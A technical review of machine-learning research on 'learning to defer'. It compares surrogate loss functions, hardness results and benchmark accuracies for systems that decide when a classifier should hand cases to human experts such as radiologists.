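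For arbitrary data, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists even for two half-spaces if the algorithm may output any kind of function, according to *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024). Alman and colleagues have since found the first algorithm for two half-spaces whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of measurements, n. The exponent in its running time is roughly √n times a power of log n, which is still far from polynomial.

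Ordinary linear classification has a similar worst case. Even when a straight boundary classifies 99% of the points correctly, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find one that classifies 51% correctly, unless P = NP. Mozannar and colleagues use this to extend their theorem to data without a perfect pair, by adding an expert who is always wrong and so never helps. But engineers routinely train linear classifiers on noisy data with good results, so a worst-case theorem of this kind is a poor guide to how gradient descent will do on ordinary data.

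The theorem implies that any loss guaranteed to lead to the perfect linear pair must be non-convex. Gradient descent can minimise a convex loss efficiently because such a loss has no poor local minima, so a convex loss with this guarantee would provide the fast algorithm that the theorem rules out. With a non-convex loss, gradient descent may get stuck, but Mozannar and colleagues found that it reached zero training error on their generated linear data with their new non-convex loss.

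The extra-class loss of 2020 is convex for linear models, so it cannot have the guarantee. Mozannar and colleagues also give an example where it fails. Their model has one output for each of three labels and one for "defer", and each output can respond to only one of four groups of cases. Label 0 occurs in two groups, a large one (3/8 of all cases) where the expert is always right and a small one (1/8) where the expert is wrong. Labels 1 and 2 have one group each, and the expert is wrong on both. In the perfect arrangement, the system defers the large group, and the output for label 0 responds to the small one.

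The extra-class loss also contains a term for the correct label of each deferred case. If an output scores 3 on its own group and 0 elsewhere, the two groups with label 0 contribute 1.25 to the average loss in the perfect arrangement. Moving the output for label 0 to the large group lowers their contribution to 0.73. The classifier then correctly labels cases that the expert already handles, but has to guess on the small group.

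### Finding the best pair exactly

For problems of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues found the best linear pair with a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each training case i has two yes-or-no variables. One, r_i, is 1 if the rule defers the case, and the other, t_i, is 1 if the classifier is wrong about it. With e_i equal to 1 if the expert is wrong, the number of system errors is

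sum over cases of [ (1 − r_i) · t_i + r_i · e_i ]

The value of e_i is known from the data, so the second term is linear. The first term is a product of two unknowns, but since both are 0 or 1, it equals max(0, t_i − r_i). The program replaces this product with a new variable that must be at least 0 and at least t_i − r_i, which makes the whole sum linear. Minimising the sum lowers the variable to the larger of those two values, so it equals the product.

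More conditions connect these variables to the weights. If r_i is 1, the rule's total for case i must be at least a small positive number, γ, and if r_i is 0, it must be at most −γ. Without this gap, setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the conditions. A deferral cap adds one condition, that the sum of the r_i is at most b times the number of cases. Fairness requirements that are linear in these variables can be added just as easily.

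A program for 1,000 cases has 2,000 yes-or-no variables. Commercial solvers can handle fairly large instances, but the hardness theorem still applies. The running time grew with the size of the training set. It also grew with the number of measurements until there were about as many measurements as cases, after which a perfect solution became easier to find.

The integer program can be used even when no perfect pair exists. In one test with 1,000 cases, where the best achievable error was 7.5%, its solution had a test error of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best older method, the extra-class loss. The gap from the best achievable error is probably due to overfitting, since minimising the training errors exactly also means fitting the random ones, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that users need to limit the weights carefully. With 30 measurements, 1,000 training cases and weights between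 −1 and 1, their theoretical upper bound on the error rate for new cases is above 400%, so it is uninformative at this scale.

### The benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues then compared the methods on generated data, simulated experts and human answers. To generate data with a perfect pair, they drew cases with 30 measurements each from a mixture of Gaussian clusters and picked two half-spaces at random, one for the classifier and one for the rule. For the kept cases, the classifier's half-space determined the labels, and the expert was wrong 30% of the time. The deferred cases had labels chosen at random with equal probability, and the expert always got them right.

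The researchers split each dataset five times into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. On each dataset, all methods used the same learning rate and number of training rounds. The researchers kept the version with the best validation accuracy and also tuned the weight α in the extra-class loss. The table gives the system accuracy of five older methods. In selective prediction, an ordinary classifier defers whenever its confidence is below a cut-off chosen on the validation data.

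| Dataset | Selective prediction | Separate training | Extra class | Differentiable triage | Gated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, perfect pair exists | 88.2% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 87.0% | 99.2% |
| Generated, no perfect pair | 79.7% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-K, expert knows 5 of 10 classes | 74.7% | 62.1% | 78.5% | 74.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
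| CIFAR-10H | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Hatespeech | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.9% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 65.5% | 60.4% |
| X-rays, pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
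| X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 89.4% | 89.4% |

CIFAR-K is the 2020 simulation with a much smaller network of three convolutional layers. ImageNet-16H has 1,200 photographs from 16 classes, in four versions with different amounts of noise.

The gated loss had the best result of all methods on the data with a perfect pair, at 99.2%, compared with 97.9% for the paper's own new loss. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Mozannar and colleagues write that all earlier approaches fail to find a good pair in this setting. They make a similar statement about a plot of accuracy against the amount of training data, though the plot and the table with these results may come from different runs.

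The high score is also expected in theory, because the gated loss has realizable consistency, as the same paper notes. On the deferred side, the labels are coin tosses that a linear classifier cannot predict, so its log loss stays near 0.69 while the expert's is zero, and the gate learns to defer. On the kept side, the classifier's loss can fall to almost zero while the expert is wrong 30% of the time, so the gate learns to keep. A perfect pair of straight boundaries suits this loss unusually well, but its success did not carry over to image networks on CIFAR-K, where it was the worst method, at 55.0%.

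Differentiable triage did worse than selective prediction on ten of the twelve tasks, although selective prediction trains an ordinary classifier and doesn't learn where the expert is weak. On the noisiest photographs, it trailed by 10.1 points. Each of those test sets has only about 240 photographs, so the one-point differences between other methods may be due to chance, but a ten-point gap over five splits is unlikely to be. Triage clearly beat separate training only on CIFAR-K. On both X-ray tasks, triage and the gated loss have identical scores, which would make sense if both sent every image to the radiologist.

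Most of the other differences on real data are small. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) repeated the tests on COMPAS, Hatespeech and CIFAR-10H in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, using six losses and leaving out triage and the gated loss. On each dataset, the six losses were within 0.9 points of one another, whether or not they had realizable consistency. The guarantee matters more on data built to have a perfect solution. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports a test on such data with two experts, where losses with the guarantee reached nearly 100% accuracy and two losses without it did not.

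### Training only on the expert's mistakes

Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that differentiable triage was designed for several expert answers per case, but the benchmark provided only one. They therefore compared the classifier and the expert using a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

Both sets of experiments include Hatespeech. Triage had the lowest error of the methods Okati and colleagues tested with the annotators' vote shares, but the lowest accuracy in the table above with a single randomly drawn annotator. The classifiers also differed, so the number of answers may not be the only reason for the different results.

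An invented example shows how single answers can do harm. Suppose 100 patients have X-rays that look the same to the classifier, and 80 of them have pneumonia. The radiologist misses pneumonia in 20% of the patients who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 90% of those who don't.

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 64 | 16 |
| Healthy | 2 | 18 |

She is wrong about 34 patients. A classifier that answers "pneumonia" every time is wrong about only 20, so it should keep them all.

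A wrong answer given without a probability has no finite log loss, so let the radiologist's loss be 2 when she is wrong and 0 when she is right. A classifier trained on all 100 patients gives each of them a 0.8 probability of pneumonia. Its log loss is 0.22 on each sick patient and 1.61 on each healthy one. Both losses are between 0 and 2, so the radiologist has a lower loss than the classifier exactly when she is right.

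If the training loop ranks patients by these observed losses and the cap is loose, the classifier keeps exactly the 34 patients she got wrong, of whom 16 have pneumonia and 18 are healthy. After training on them, it gives pneumonia a probability of 0.47 and so predicts "healthy", which is wrong for 80 of the 100 patients. Its losses are now 0.75 on the sick and 0.64 on the healthy, again between 0 and 2, so the next ranking gives the same assignment and the loop does not recover.

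The second network, which has to predict the assignment from the image, is given 66 patients marked "defer" and 34 marked "keep". It therefore defers all of them, and the system is wrong 34% of the time. A better deferral rule would no longer help, because deferring is the best choice once the classifier has learned the wrong answer.

Comparing expected losses avoids this. Before the retraining, the classifier's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, and the radiologist's is 0.34 × 2 = 0.68. So the classifier keeps all 100 patients, still answers "pneumonia" and is wrong 20% of the time.

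The failure is a form of selection on the outcome. The classifier needs to learn how common pneumonia is among patients with such an X-ray, but it trains only on those the radiologist got wrong. Because she misjudges healthy patients much more often than sick ones, healthy patients are heavily overrepresented in the training data. If she were wrong about 30% of both groups, the classifier would train on 24 sick and 6 healthy patients and still learn the correct 80%. The deferral rule could still fail, because 70 of the 100 patients would have the target "defer". If the rule deferred all 100, the system would be wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%.

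With losses of 0 and 1, as in the benchmark, the result depends on how the program breaks ties. In the original example, the ordinary classifier and the radiologist are both right about 64 patients and both wrong about 18. If ties go to the classifier, it keeps 98 patients and the system's error is 20%. If ties go to the radiologist, the classifier keeps only the 16 sick patients she missed. The classifier still learns to answer "pneumonia", but the second network learns to defer and the error is 34%.

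A similar problem could explain the result on the generated data with a perfect pair. On the kept side, the classifier can be right every time, but the expert is also right 70% of the time. If those ties go to the expert, most targets on that side are "defer", and the system may learn to defer everything. If the two sides are the same size, the expert alone is right 85% of the time, close to the 87.0% that triage scored.

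Several radiologist readings per patient would prevent the failure in the X-ray example. Radiologists with these error rates have an average loss of 0.4 on the sick patients and 1.8 on the healthy ones. The ordinary classifier's losses are lower in both groups, at 0.22 and 1.61, so it keeps every patient. If each patient has only one reading, a hospital can instead train a model to predict from the image how often the radiologist is wrong. For these X-rays, the model would learn a rate of about 34%. Separate training already includes such a model and scored 91.8% on the generated data with a perfect pair.

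## From 2023: losses that let the classifier fit a case or defer it

Differentiable triage assigns each training case entirely to either the classifier or the expert, which is risky when the only evidence is a single answer from the expert. The extra-class loss of 2020 has the opposite fault of training the classifier at full weight on cases that the system already defers. Mozannar and colleagues published a loss between these extremes along with their benchmark. When the expert is right about a case, this loss can be low if the system fits the correct label, defers, or does any mixture of the two.

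### The probability that the team is right

Let π be the probability of deferring, p the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and q the probability that the expert gives to it. The probability that the team answers correctly is

(1 − π) · p + π · q

The new loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. The gated loss takes the two logarithms before averaging, which can give a very different value. With π = 0.5, p = 0.01 and q = 0.9, the team is right with probability 0.455, so the new loss is 0.79. The gated loss is 0.5 × 4.61 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 2.36. Nearly all of that comes from the classifier, even though an expert who is very likely to be right answers half the time.

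The gated loss is never the smaller of the two because, by Jensen's inequality, the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean. Mozannar and colleagues' real goal is the team's average accuracy, and they use the same inequality to justify working with logarithms, but it is reversed in their paper. The correct direction suits their purpose better, because it means that raising the mean logarithm raises a lower bound on accuracy. For example, if the team is right with a probability of 0.9 on one X-ray and 0.5 on another, its average accuracy is 0.7. The mean of the two logarithms is −0.40, which corresponds to a lower bound of 0.67.

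The idea was not entirely new. Wilder and colleagues had blended the classifier's and the person's answers in 2020 before measuring the loss, and with log loss and no charge for asking, their objective has the same form. What differs is how the network computes the probabilities. Mozannar and colleagues use the outputs of the extra-class loss, so f_y is again the fraction for the correct label and f_D the fraction for deferring. The classifier's own probability p is f_y divided by the total for all labels, and 1 − π is that same total, so (1 − π) · p is simply f_y. The expert gives only a label, so q is 1 or 0. The loss becomes

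L = −2 · log( f_y + (1 if h = y, otherwise 0) · f_D )

They also tried a gate with a separate score of its own, but the shared scores worked better. (In one line of the derivation, the printed formula leaves the "defer" score out of the denominator. That version could fall without limit as the score rises. The main definition and the code in the appendix are correct.)

With a base-2 logarithm, the factor 2 makes the loss an upper limit on the number of errors. If the classifier keeps a case and gets it wrong when the expert would have been right, some wrong label has a fraction at least as large as each of f_y and f_D. Those two then add up to at most 2/3, and the loss is at least 1.17. If the system makes an error on a case the expert gets wrong, f_y is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 2. The system therefore makes no errors when the loss is near zero. The scaling argument for the gated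 loss applies here, so the new loss also has realizable consistency.

### Why the classifier can specialise

Consider a case that the expert gets right, with fractions of 0.2 for the correct label, 0.6 for "defer" and 0.2 for all the wrong labels together. The gradient of the new loss on the label's score, before the factor 2, is

f_y − f_y / (f_y + f_D) = 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05

and on the "defer" score it is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. Gradient descent raises a score whose gradient is negative. The table compares this with the older losses. The gated loss has a separate gate here, with π = 0.6 and p = 0.5.

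| Loss | Gradient on the correct label's score | Gradient on the "defer" score |
|---|---|---|
| Gated loss (2018) | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Extra class (2020) | −0.60 | +0.20 |
| New loss (2023), before the factor 2 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Mozannar and Sontag's loss pushes the label's score up twelve times as hard as the new loss does, and it also pushes the deferral score down, although deferring would be correct. The gap widens as the system becomes more confident in deferring. At f_D = 0.98 and f_y = 0.01, Mozannar and Sontag's loss still pushes the label's score up at almost full strength, while the new loss has a gradient of only −0.0001 on that score. With the new loss, a small model can therefore use its capacity on other cases.

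If the expert is wrong, f_D drops out of the formula and the new loss is ordinary log loss with "defer" as one more wrong answer. In the example, this makes the gradient on the label's score −0.8. The classifier therefore learns mainly from the expert's mistakes and from cases the system does not yet defer.

Learning only from the expert's mistakes was what went wrong in the triage example with 100 identical X-rays, where the radiologist was right about 64 of the 80 sick patients and 2 of the 20 healthy ones. The average of the new loss over all 100, leaving out the factor 2, is

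−[ 0.16 · log f_P + 0.18 · log f_H + 0.64 · log(f_P + f_D) + 0.02 · log(f_H + f_D) ]

where f_P is the fraction for pneumonia and f_H the fraction for healthy. Its minimum is at f_P = 0.8, f_H = 0.2 and f_D = 0. The classifier keeps every patient, answers "pneumonia" and is wrong about 20, which is the best possible result. The 66 patients whom the radiologist judged correctly still count towards the labels as long as the system does not defer them, so the classifier learns the true rate of pneumonia.

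### The cost and a partial remedy

Mozannar and colleagues point out that a classifier trained this way may be badly wrong on the deferred cases. These can make up a large part of the data. The classifier also learns from fewer examples. If a hospital has 10,000 labelled X-rays and the system confidently defers 4,000 that the radiologist reads correctly, those 4,000 contribute almost nothing to the classifier's training.

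Their remedy is to mix in ordinary log loss on every case:

L = α · [new loss] + (1 − α) · (−log p)

This α is different from the α in the 2020 loss. The second term has no effect on the "defer" score, because p depends only on the labels' scores. Even a small weight on this term changes the classifier's training considerably. In the example above, p is 0.5, so ordinary log loss has a gradient of −0.5 on the label's score. With α = 0.9, and again without the factor 2, the total gradient is 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.095, and more than half of that comes from the ordinary loss.

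The mixture is not realizable-consistent. With the single cut-off for adults and children, the ordinary loss also counts the deferred children whom the adults' cut-off of 0.6 misclassifies. Moving the cut-off towards 0.4 can therefore lower the total loss, even though the classifier then makes errors on adults. Because the "defer" score and the label scores no longer balance as the theory requires, Mozannar and colleagues defer when the "defer" score exceeds the highest label score by a margin chosen on validation data.

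They also varied α. At small values, the system behaved like selective prediction, and the people's accuracy on deferred cases was at its lowest. This is expected, because at α = 0 nothing trains the "defer" score and the margin is little more than a cut-off on the classifier's confidence. As α approached 1, the system adapted better to the person's strengths.

In the benchmark, with α tuned for each dataset, the new loss did best on five of the twelve tasks and was never more than 1.3 percentage points behind the best method. Its largest lead was on the generated data without a perfect pair, where its accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 83.9% for the best older method. In the separate test on such data with 1,000 training cases, its error of 17.8% was between those of the exact integer program and the extra-class loss. On the CIFAR images with simulated experts, it beat the second-best method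 by 0.8 points, averaged over experts of different strength. On real data, its leads were at most half a point. For two further X-ray conditions, no method did better than the radiologists alone, and the new loss deferred to them.

These scores come from the tuned mixture, so on most datasets they are probably weak evidence about the pure loss and its guarantee. They also don't show how much the classifier specialised, because the benchmark reports the accuracy of the whole system.

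### Looking for both guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss is also consistent, meaning that its minimum over all possible functions gives an ideal division. Mao, Mohri and Zhong took up the question in 2024 by rewriting the system error. Let c be the cost of deferring a case, which is 0 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, or any number in between. The system's loss on the case equals

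c · (1 if the output is not y) + (1 − c) · (1 if the output is neither y nor "defer")

If the system answers y, both terms are zero. If it defers, only the first remains, and the loss is c. If it gives a wrong label, the two add up to 1. Replacing each yes-or-no condition with a smooth function Ψ gives a family of losses:

L = c · Ψ(f_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(f_y + f_D)

With Ψ(t) = −log t and c equal to 0 or 1, this loss is the 2023 loss without its factor of 2. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the loss is linear in the fractions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that a loss in this family has realizable consistency if Ψ never increases, is above zero at 2/3 and falls to zero at 1. As before, the model class must allow multiplying all scores by a constant.

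For the linear version they also proved ordinary consistency, for any costs between 0 and 1. With n labels, if the average loss is within u of its minimum over all functions, the system error is within (n + 1) · u of the best possible. For example, if there are ten labels and the average loss is within 0.001 of its minimum, the system error is at most 1.1 percentage points above the best possible. The linear version therefore has both kinds of consistency, which answers the open question of whether any loss can have both.

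Their paper states a similar result for the logarithmic version, with √(2u) in place of (n + 1) · u. This would settle the question for the 2023 loss as well, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on some input, and the expert always gives the first. The average loss is then

−[ 0.5 · log(f_1 + f_D) + 0.3 · log f_2 + 0.2 · log f_3 ]

Its minimum requires f_2 = 0.3, f_3 = 0.2 and f_1 + f_D = 0.5, but the 0.5 can be split in any way. If f_1 and f_D are both 0.25, the largest fraction is the 0.3 for the second label, so the system gives that answer and is wrong 70% of the time. Answering with the first label or deferring would be wrong only 50% of the time. Training that starts from equal scores would end at this split, because f_1 and f_D receive equal gradients at every step.

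The loss can also defer too little when the expert has information of their own. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia with a probability of 0.7 and the radiologist is right 72% of the time whatever the label is. The loss is smallest at 0.48 for pneumonia and 0.38 for "defer", so the classifier keeps the X-ray and is right 70% of the time. The system would defer only if the radiologist were right more than 75% of the time.

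Both failures come from the property that lets the classifier specialise. When the expert is right, the loss depends only on the sum f_y + f_D, so the total can be split between the correct label and deferral in a way that leaves each scoring below a wrong answer. The linear version avoids this because minimising it puts all the weight on the options most likely to be right.

The linear version also permits specialising. In the earlier example, its gradients are −0.04 on the label's score and −0.12 on the "defer" score. However, a classifier trained with it learns slowly from bad mistakes. If the expert is wrong and f_y is 0.01, the gradient on the label's score is −0.99 with log loss but −0.0099 with the linear loss.

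Mao, Mohri and Zhong found little difference in system accuracy on real data, but on CIFAR-10H the losses differed in how many images the classifier kept. It kept about 77% with the linear version and with one between linear and logarithmic, compared with 64% to 68% under the four older losses, at the same accuracy of 96% to 97%. The volunteers therefore had to label roughly a third fewer images. The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy on deferred images, so it is not clear whether specialising contributed to this.

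### More than one expert

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the family to J experts in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*. Each expert j has a cost c_j and a fraction f_j for deferring to that expert:

L = (c_1 + … + c_J + 1 − J) · Ψ(f_y) + sum over experts of [ (1 − c_j) · Ψ(f_y + f_j) ]

They prove that this loss is realizable consistent for two or more experts if Ψ falls to 0 at 1 and rises to 1 at 0. The second condition excludes the logarithm, which has no upper limit. It has to, because if there are two experts and both are right, the first weight is 0 + 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, and with the logarithm the loss could then fall without limit as f_y approaches zero. The linear version avoids this problem and simplifies to 1 minus the total fraction for all the correct options. It is also consistent, with a factor of n + J in place of n + 1.

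In the main experiment, one simulated expert was right about the first 30% of the classes and another about the next 30%. The table compares the linear version with two older losses that lack realizable consistency.

| Images | Accuracy, older losses | Accuracy, linear loss | Kept by the classifier, older losses | Kept by the classifier, linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9–92.0% | 92.2% | 63–67% | 39% |
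| CIFAR-100 | 64.1–64.9% | 65.4% | 40–49% | 34% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.8–95.9% | 96.1% | 65–79% | 27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.6–50.9% | 51.1% | 46–47% | 22% |

The two experts together cover 60% of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the classifier kept 39% of the images, almost exactly the rest. A specialising classifier should divide the images this way. Under the older losses, the classifier kept many images that an expert would have answered without error. Despite the better division, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.5 points over the better of the older losses. Large image networks apparently had little to gain from giving up those classes. Mao and colleagues say they expected to match the older losses on such data, and to beat them only where a perfect solution exists.

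They also proposed a loss for choosing among experts when the classifier is already fixed. It raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points over an earlier loss of the same kind, without any specialising.

### When joint training weakens the classifier

A specialised classifier does badly on the cases it defers, whereas an *underfitted* one has failed to learn patterns it could have learned, including on the cases it keeps. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that existing losses can encourage underfitting when the penalty for deferring is high.

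The general form of the extra-class loss shows how this can happen. It weights each option by the largest penalty on the case minus that option's own penalty. Suppose asking the expert adds a penalty of 0.1 and the expert is wrong. Deferring then has the largest penalty, 1.1. A wrong label has a penalty of 1, so its weight is 0.1, and the correct label has a weight of 1.1. Without the added penalty for asking, the wrong labels would have zero weight.

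With ten labels, the minimum for this case gives the correct label a fraction of 0.55 and each wrong one 0.05. With a hundred labels, the 99 small weights add up to 9.9, and the correct label's fraction drops to 0.10. That is still eleven times as large as any other label's fraction, so the loss remains consistent. But most of the target weight is now on wrong labels, and a network trained on limited data may fail to learn the small difference between the correct label and the others. A proof in the supplementary material, for a loss made of separate yes-or-no parts, contains the same kind of term, which gives every label an extra weight equal to the largest cost minus 1.

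Narasimhan and colleagues responded by fitting the deferral rule after training the classifier. Only the rule's yes-or-no decision then needs a smooth substitute, so the training loss can be closer to the real one. They confirmed the benefit in tests where models deferred to experts and where small models deferred to larger ones. Because the classifier is trained separately, it does not specialise in the cases it keeps.

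Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, kept joint training but changed the loss. Their method uses what the model has learned so far to remove the redundant weight on wrong labels, and can modify several existing losses without making them inconsistent. They also bounded how far the system's error can exceed the lowest possible error, and reported better results than existing methods. They aimed to restore an ordinary well-fitted classifier rather than let it give up the expert's cases.

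*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) shows that with several experts, underfitting appears even when there is no penalty for asking them. The extra-class loss adds a log term for every expert who is right. At its minimum, all the fractions share the denominator 1 + a_1 + … + a_J, where a_j is expert j's probability of being right. Suppose the most probable label has a probability of 0.95 and one expert is right 90% of the time. The label's fraction is 0.50 and the expert's is 0.47. With ten copies of that expert, the fractions are 0.095 and 0.090. The copies add no information and the classifier is still the best choice, but its lead has shrunk from 0.026 to 0.005, so a small estimation error can reverse it.

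That paper's remedy is to reward only the highest-scoring correct expert in each case. The correct label keeps its full weight, so the classifier still has to fit deferred cases. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, Montreuil and colleagues found that training also pushes down the score of every other correct expert, just as if that expert had been wrong. An expert with a small early lead therefore tends to keep it, and one who is excellent on a rare type of case may never be chosen. In a simulation of this, the system never chose the specialist on cases that both the specialist and another expert got right.

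### Two estimates in place of an extra class

Montreuil and colleagues propose to stop treating "defer" as a class. The network gives the labels probabilities p_y that add up to 1. For each expert it separately estimates a probability u_j that this expert is right. With t_j equal to 1 if expert j is right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

L = −log p_y − (λ/J) · sum over experts of [ t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j) ]

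The system defers to the expert with the largest u_j if that u_j is larger than the probability of the most probable label. Otherwise it answers with that label. λ sets the weight of the experts' part of the loss. When the loss is minimized over all functions, p equals the true label probabilities and each u_j equals the true probability that expert j is right. For an X-ray with label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a radiologist who is right 60% of the time, the outputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, whereas minimizing the extra-class loss gives each of these values divided by 1.6.

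Their main theorem says that if the loss is within u of its minimum, the system error is within

max( √2, √(2J/λ) ) · √u

of the best possible. With one expert, λ = 1 and a gap of 0.0001, that is 1.4 percentage points. The factor does not grow with the number of experts if λ grows in proportion to it.

The classifier's part of this loss is ordinary log loss on every case, with no weight that depends on an expert. If the classifier and the experts' estimates use separate networks, the method is equivalent to training the two parts separately. Montreuil and colleagues make the same observation, and in one test, accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points between training both parts at once and training one after the other. If the two parts share a network, the expert's answers can help shape the features that both use. Either way, the classifier learns the same task and does not specialise in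 the cases it keeps.

In their first large test, a network learned CIFAR-10 alongside simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped.

| Training loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier alone, 8 experts | Classifier alone, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary training, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Extra class for each expert | 81.5% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
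| Extra classes, one correct expert rewarded | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Linear loss of 2025 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

The systems did badly as a whole, so specialisation can't excuse the classifiers' low scores on their own. With the extra-class loss and 32 experts, the classifier alone would have been 87.2% accurate on all the images, but the system reached only 71.2%, so most of the damage came from deferring the wrong images. The classifier trained with the linear loss did no better than random guessing. It seems to have deferred every case, which fits that loss's weak gradients. Once the system defers nearly everything, the correct label's fraction is tiny, and even the experts' mistakes hardly train the classifier. The same loss had worked on CIFAR-10 in tests by Mao and colleagues, where each expert knew a separate set of classes, so the outcome probably depends on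 the experts and the training settings.

For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the researchers copied a panel of eight specialists two or four times. Separating the estimates also beat the extra-class loss here, in all 36 matched comparisons. The advantage was still 2.2 to 2.5 points when the classifier and the experts' estimates had separate networks, so sharing features cannot explain it, though sharing them added another 0.3 to 0.4 points.

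With human answers the differences were small. On CIFAR-10H, with 5 to 20 volunteers' answers per image, the new method was 96.2% accurate and most of the alternatives were between 95.3% and 96.0%. It deferred less than the other methods in nearly every run. In a fourth test, on predicting forest types with five trained models as experts, the system was 93.4% accurate but its classifier alone was 94.1% accurate, so it would have done better without deferring.

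None of these tests included the 2023 loss, and only the one on CIFAR-10H used a simple classifier, a linear model on top of a frozen network. They show that estimating the two probabilities separately is safer than making labels and experts share one total, especially with many experts, but not that it is better than specialising when the classifier has limited capacity. With the single cut-off for adults and children, separate estimates would still produce a compromise that misreads some patients, even if the radiologist read every child's X-ray.
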